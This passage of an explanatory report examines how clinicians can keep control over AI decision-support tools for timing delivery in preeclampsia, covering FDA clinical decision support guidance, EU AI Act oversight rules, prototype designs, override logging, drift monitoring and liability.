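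Each question in both tests also covers only one moment in the patient's care. Some women in ObGynLongBench had several questions at different stages of pregnancy, and all 17 models did worse on the later ones, by 5.4 percentage points on average. But the models answered each question separately and never had to revise their earlier advice. A more realistic test would reveal a record day by day and ask for a plan each time. The advice should change when the woman's platelets fall, but not on a day when nothing has happened.

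No doctor in either study used the advice to treat a patient. As with the displays in labour, any effect on care depends on whether clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice, and a fluent explanation may make a mistake harder to spot. Researchers could first run a model on current patients without showing staff its answers, and count how often it recommended earlier or later delivery than staff chose, though this wouldn't show which choice was better. To measure clinical benefit, they would have to randomly assign clinical teams to work with or without the model and then follow the mothers and babies.

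## Rules and working arrangements that keep clinicians in charge

Developers of decision-support tools usually promise that the clinician will make the final decision. That promise can involve four powers: to see the basis for the tool's output, to disagree with it, to take a different action in time, and to stop the tool. A clinician may have one of these powers without the others.

Suppose a woman is 35 weeks pregnant and has preeclampsia without severe features. At 6 pm, a screen on the ward advises "Deliver tonight". For the doctor on duty, the four powers would mean:

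- **See the basis:** she can find out which results led to the advice, how old they are, and what risks the tool estimates for mother and baby.
- **Disagree:** she can record a plan to wait.
- **Act otherwise in time:** she can get the induction cancelled and find a midwife to monitor the woman overnight.
- **Stop the tool:** she can switch off the advice for this woman, and someone on duty can switch it off for the whole ward if it is faulty.

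Correcting bad advice takes the first three powers in turn. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors notice the error in 50% of wrong recommendations, say so in 80% of those cases, and get a different plan carried out in time in 75% of the cases where they speak up:

0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.30

Doctors corrected only 30 of every 100 wrong recommendations, although the screen always had an override button. If every doctor who noticed an error had spoken up, the figure would have risen only to about 38.

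### The FDA: who checks the software?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which tools the agency regulates as medical devices. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued earlier that month. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria it interprets come from a 2016 law. Software for clinicians is exempt from device regulation only if it meets all four.

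| Criterion | The "deliver tonight" screen |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from monitors and laboratory instruments | Fails if it reads the baby's heart tracing |
| It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results and published studies | Passes if it uses blood pressures, blood results and trial data |
| It supports the clinician's decision without directing it | Probably fails with "deliver tonight" alone, but could pass with a comparison of delivering and waiting |
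| It lets the clinician review the basis independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the advice | Fails if she cannot see the basis or has no time to check it |

A tool that fails any of the four criteria can still be legal, but the FDA can oversee it as a device, which may include a review before sale. If a tool meets all four, the clinician's own check largely replaces the regulator's, so it matters a great deal whether she can really make that check.

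The FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should flag missing or unexpected data and put the most important information first. For example, a doctor should be able to see when the advice is based on that afternoon's platelet count and when the record has no recent growth scan.

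Disclosing general facts about a model is not enough alone to meet the fourth criterion. In one of the FDA's examples, the makers of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram disclose that they trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The tool still fails the criterion because clinicians cannot see which parts of the patient's record it used or which variables most influenced the advice.

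Software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" also fails the criterion that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, because they are unlikely to have time to do so. The FDA says automation bias increases when people must act urgently. One example in its guidance is a tool that analyses uterine signals and the baby's heart rate to time a caesarean at term. The tool fails all four criteria for non-device software, so it is a device.

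The guidance does not define "time-critical" in hours. A prediction of heart problems in the next 24 hours is regulated, while an estimate of complications in the 90 days after a lung transplant is not. "Deliver tonight" probably counts as time-critical, and "consider delivery this week" might not. The two-day risk from PIERS-ML is somewhere in between. A developer could be tempted to delete "tonight" to avoid regulation, even though staff would act just as quickly without it.

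The FDA also considers how often measurements are taken. It treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, but accepts daily results from a routine blood panel as ordinary medical information. A tool that tracked the woman's blood pressure every hour overnight might therefore be a device, while one that used a single reading from each ward round might not.

Under the guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In preeclampsia without severe features at 35 weeks, both delivering and waiting can be reasonable, so this exception would not cover "deliver tonight". It would not cover advice after a seizure either, because that decision is time-critical. It fits preeclampsia at 37 weeks better, since guidelines recommend delivery then and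 the team usually has time to check the advice.

According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear support in the law. The time limit at least seems easy to defend, because the law requires that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and nobody can do that for a complex model in two minutes.

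All this applies only to software for professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, so an app that helped a pregnant woman compare delivery with waiting would be one, even if it used the same figures as the clinician's software.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice faults, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

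That covers fairly well a clinician's ability to see the basis for a recommendation, disagree with it and stop the tool. Whether the clinician can act differently in time depends more on the hospital. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no staffing level. Even if the "deliver tonight" screen has a clear explanation and a working stop button, a doctor alone with 15 patients might not have time to act differently.

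Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. European device law generally requires this for software that informs treatment decisions, so a delivery-timing tool would probably be high-risk.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software used only for convenience, efficiency or to help users in other ways unrelated to safety no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, written before the amendment passed, suggests the change could matter for a range of digital health tools.

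For a stand-alone delivery tool the change makes little difference, because the software is itself the device. It could matter when a larger system includes a feature that summarises the woman's notes. The maker might call that feature user assistance, but if the summary left out a falling platelet count, the failure could endanger her.

The amendment also changed the dates:

| Date | What applies to AI in medical devices |
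|---|---|
| Since 2 February 2025 | Hospitals and developers have duties on staff AI literacy. The 2026 amendment requires them to support its development but not to guarantee any level. |
| By 2 August 2027 | The European Commission must specify where device law can replace some AI Act requirements |
| From 2 August 2028 | Article 14 and the other main high-risk rules apply |
| By 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply, including older ones |

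Article 14 therefore does not yet bind the makers of a delivery-timing device. The European Union left the article's wording unchanged, but the Commission may limit its requirements, among others, where device law gives equal or better protection, so makers' duties for a particular device could be narrower by the time they take effect.

If a company lawfully puts a tool on the market before August 2028, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until the company significantly changes its design. However, the 2030 deadline may still apply to tools made for public hospitals. In the meantime, existing device and data-protection law applies. The Commission has also proposed making device law the main regime for medical AI, according to Mondaq.

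### What obstetricians have asked for

Foo, Choolani and colleagues (2026), in *Managing maternity*, argue that AI should "complement, not replace human expertise" and that clinician oversight should remain central. They want clinicians to learn enough about AI to evaluate its outputs critically. For ultrasound tools, they call for tests at several sites, explicit reports of how the tools fail, and a way to pass difficult cases to a person. The article appeared in a journal published on behalf of FIGO, but it presents the views of its 18 authors, not FIGO policy.

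Foo and colleagues also look forward to "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks without constant human guidance. Such systems would be hard to combine with oversight of delivery timing. If the software had already booked an operating theatre and called the team, a doctor who wanted to wait would have to undo those steps. A delivery tool should therefore not take such steps until a clinician and the woman have decided.

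They also suggest that software could take account of patients' preferences by analysing data from similar patients. For delivery timing, this would be a poor substitute for asking the woman herself.

### GE HealthCare's prototype

GE HealthCare's *Announcing research on multi-agent AI architecture for clinical decision support* describes a chatbot for maternity wards. In one demonstration, a care team must decide whether to induce labour in a woman with signs of preeclampsia or keep monitoring her. A planning component looks at her data and possible delivery dates. Separate components assess the risks to the mother and the baby, and another step combines the results with guideline excerpts in one structured view. Rule checks compare her data with guideline thresholds.

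Clinicians must confirm the outputs of GE HealthCare's system, which the company says are not recommendations. The system does not answer questions outside the scope of the research. The company labels the work "Concept only", has no regulatory clearance to sell it, and reports no test results.

Keeping the two risks separate avoids the problems of a combined score. The citations would help the doctor check part of the basis, since she could open the hospital's protocol and see whether the quoted passage applies to a woman at 35 weeks. But a citation to a guideline does not show where a risk estimate came from or whether it is accurate. The two risk checks are also not independent second opinions, because both may be wrong if the software retrieves an old platelet count.

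The confirmation step is harder to judge. If the output is not a recommendation, clicking "confirm" might mean that the doctor has read it, that the facts are correct, or that she agrees with a plan. Which of these she meant would matter a great deal after a bad outcome. A better screen would ask her to confirm the facts and then record her own plan separately.

A system that declines out-of-scope questions avoids some errors, such as giving advice about a twin pregnancy when it was built for pregnancies with one baby, but it can still give wrong answers to questions within its scope.

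### The oxytocin design

*Optimizing Real-Time Oxytocin Administration to Prevent Postpartum Hemorrhage* proposes a different division of work. The physician sets an acceptable dose range for a short period and a threshold that splits the range in two. The software recommends the upper or lower part as labour progresses, and the physician picks the exact dose within that part. When the period ends, the physician sets a new range.

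Suppose the physician allows 2 to 10 units for the next hour, with a threshold of 6. If the software recommends the range above 6, she might choose 7. The software cannot recommend 12, even if its data strongly support a high dose.

The researchers estimate that their learned rules would cut average blood loss from 321 mL to between 115 and 150 mL. They made this estimate by reweighting old records, so it has the same weaknesses as other offline scores, and such a large reduction needs a trial before anyone relies on it. The rules also aim to minimise only the mother's blood loss. Too much oxytocin can make contractions so frequent that the baby gets too little oxygen, so the physician would have to protect the baby through the range she sets.

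The design gives the physician strong control in advance but less afterwards. As described, she chooses a dose within the part of the range that the software recommends, with no separate step for rejecting that part. If the baby's heart rate dropped halfway through the hour, she would need to be able to change the range at once. The system is also meant to reduce continuous bedside monitoring, which could make such a drop harder to notice in time.

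### Adapting it to delivery timing

For delivery timing, clinicians could set the limits and the danger signs, and the tool could compare the options within those limits. A named clinician would then decide with the woman. The example below uses invented settings for the woman at 35 weeks.

| Step | Who does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Senior doctor with the woman | No planned birth until 24 hours after the first steroid dose; birth by 37 weeks |
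| Set triggers | Senior doctor | Call her at once if platelets fall below 100, a severe headache persists or the baby's tracing is worrying |
| Compare options | Tool | Birth tomorrow evening, in three days or at 37 weeks, with separate risks for mother and baby |
| Decide | Named doctor with the woman | Wait tonight |
| Renew | Day team | The limits expire at 8 am |

The tool's limits would prevent it from advising "Deliver tonight" while the woman is stable. If her platelet count fell to 92, the screen would show the result, its time and the trigger, and staff would call the senior doctor. The team would have agreed on this response in the afternoon, when they had time to discuss it.

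The tool needs a safe default for when limits expire. Clinicians can lower an oxytocin dose later, but they cannot reverse a birth, and continuing to wait can also be dangerous. If the day team does not renew the limits by 8 am, the tool should stop showing the comparison and prompt a review.

The arrangement could fail if busy doctors accept the same preset limits for every woman, which would put the designers back in charge. A doctor might also set a limit that excludes the best option. If an excluded option has lower estimated risks for both mother and baby, the tool should show it so that the doctor can reconsider the limit.

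American law might treat the parts of this tool differently. The FDA considers software a device if it detects a life-threatening condition and alerts a clinician, so the triggers would probably need FDA oversight. The comparison might not, since a single product can contain both regulated and unregulated functions.

### When an override exists only on paper

Staff may have an override that they can hardly ever use. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, argue that "a nominal ability to override is insufficient" if staffing, time pressure or screen design makes proper review unrealistic. Their review relies mostly on expert opinion and other reviews, and only nine of its 41 sources are empirical studies. But the practical problem is easy to see. A doctor who covers 12 women and spends five minutes checking the advice for each,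 twice a shift, needs two hours. A hospital that doesn't provide that time has in effect decided that much of the advice will go unchecked.

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The participants expected the software to reduce routine administration but add the work of supervising it. They also thought they would remain responsible for tasks they had handed over, and that real control would depend on how their organisations arranged the work. They were volunteers talking mainly about future systems in general healthcare, so the study doesn't show what happens on a labour ward.

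Hierarchy can also make an override useless. Suppose a midwife suspects that the low platelet count came from a clotted sample, but a doctor has already accepted the advice to deliver. Santangelo and colleagues point out that professional hierarchy and the design of the screen may determine whose judgement prevails. The midwife needs a way to get the test repeated and to call a senior doctor without having to persuade the first doctor.

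Many systems make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. If accepting "deliver tonight" takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, a tired doctor has a reason to accept. This can make the hospital's figures misleading. Suppose a tool gives 200 recommendations in a month and 20 are wrong. Doctors notice 10 of the errors but accept four of those recommendations anyway to avoid writing the explanation, so the log records six overrides. A manager who sees 97% agreement may conclude that the tool is excellent, but the log would look the same if only six recommendations had been wrong and doctors had overridden them all.

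Hospitals have a reason to ask for explanations when clinicians reject the software's advice, since clinicians also reject good advice, as they often did in the tracing experiment. The fairest solution is to ask for a short reason for the plan whether the doctor follows the advice or rejects it. The doctor might enter "platelets falling" for delivery or "stable, steroids not complete" for waiting. This would take a little longer for every patient, and some reasons would become routine, but following the software would no longer be the easiest choice.

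Understaffing and hierarchy limited clinicians' choices long before AI. The software adds a ready answer that anyone who disagrees now has to argue against. Developers cannot fix a ward's staffing, but a hospital can refuse to use the software's urgent advice when nobody is free to check it.

### Second opinions and logs

Requiring a second opinion only when a doctor disagrees with the tool would create the same imbalance. It makes more sense to base the requirement on the type of decision. For example, a hospital could require a second opinion for any planned birth before 37 weeks without an urgent trigger, whatever the tool advises. The second doctor should review the woman's findings before seeing the tool's advice or the first doctor's plan, because a second opinion adds little protection if both doctors start from the same wrong recommendation.

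Santangelo and colleagues recommend recording both the software's recommendations and clinicians' overrides. To reconstruct the "deliver tonight" decision, a log would need:

- the results that the tool used, with their times, and any it lacked
- the software version and the exact advice on the screen
- the doctor's plan before and after she saw the advice
- what the woman wanted
- who made the decision, the reason, and when staff acted on it

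A record of what the doctor planned before seeing the tool's advice is especially useful, because without it nobody can tell whether a doctor who delivered the baby followed the tool or had already decided to deliver.

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, hospitals will generally have to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for maternity care, because a family may bring a claim about a birth injury many years later. Hospitals also need access to logs that the supplier holds. Santangelo and colleagues advise settling this in the contract.

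Managers should be careful about using logs to judge individual clinicians. If a high override rate counts against a doctor, she will learn to accept the tool's advice. Reviewing a random sample of both accepted and rejected advice would reveal more about the tool and put less pressure on staff to comply.

### Monitoring for drift and stopping the tool

A tool can become less accurate after a hospital installs it, which developers call drift. This can happen when the laboratory buys a new analyser, the mix of patients changes, or clinical practice changes. For example, if hospitals follow the 2026 Cochrane review and offer birth from 34 weeks, a model trained on deliveries from before that change will predict longer waits before birth than occur.

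As with the preeclampsia models, doctors' decisions affect the outcomes, which makes drift hard to detect. Suppose the tool estimates that 100 women each have a 20% risk of a complication if they wait. Doctors deliver 90 of them, and three have complications. The other ten wait, and two (20%) have complications. The overall rate is 5%, so the tool seems to overestimate the risk fourfold. If the developers lowered its estimates, doctors would let more women wait, and complications might rise.

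The estimate for waiting should be compared only with outcomes among women who waited, where the rate was indeed 20%. But that is two complications in ten women, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%, and the women who waited may have differed from those who did not. One hospital would need years to detect drift from these comparisons, so hospitals should pool their results. They can notice other warning signs within days, such as a sudden rise in missing blood results or in the share of women for whom the tool advises delivery.

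The doctor on duty should also have the authority to hide the tool's advice for one patient, and a named person should have the authority to switch it off for the whole hospital at any hour, without waiting for the supplier. The screen should then show clearly that no advice is available, because staff might otherwise think that no warning means low risk. Staff also need a current guideline and enough practice to manage without the tool.

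### Liability

Negligence claims in maternity care are unusually expensive. In England, obstetric cases made up 11% of clinical negligence claims in 2025/26 but 55% of their value, according to Santangelo and colleagues. They also write that, in most legal systems, clinicians who use AI still have a duty to exercise independent judgement.

When following the tool's advice harms a patient, the doctor, the manufacturer and the hospital may share responsibility. If the doctor followed advice to "deliver tonight" although the platelet count behind it obviously belonged to another patient, her negligence might be the main issue. If the software misread a correct count, responsibility might lie more with the manufacturer. If the hospital had never tested the tool on its own patients, or had left one doctor to check every output, the hospital might be mainly responsible. A contract can divide these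 duties between the hospital and the supplier, but it cannot cancel duties that the law imposes.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. National law will still determine whether a professional was at fault and whether the fault caused the harm.

Fear of liability could make doctors less willing to override the tool. If a doctor rejects advice to deliver tonight and the woman has a stroke, the log records the override, whereas a doctor who follows the advice can cite it in her defence if the baby spends a week in intensive care. A hospital can reduce this pressure by stating in its policy that following the tool is not in itself a defence and that a reasoned override is not evidence of fault, although a court would not have to agree.

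Naming one clinician as the decision-maker makes clear whom the woman and the staff should speak to, but it carries a similar danger, because that clinician can be blamed for a decision she had no time to check. The hospital should therefore record the staffing and workload at the time as well as the clinician's name.

What counts as reasonable care may also change. Santangelo and colleagues suggest that clinicians could one day face criticism for failing to use a validated tool that guidelines recommend, while adopting a poorly tested one too early could be negligent. No tool that compares delivery with waiting for an individual woman appears to be both validated and recommended by guidelines yet. For now, a hospital that relies on such a tool without testing it locally probably takes a greater legal risk than a doctor who decides without it.
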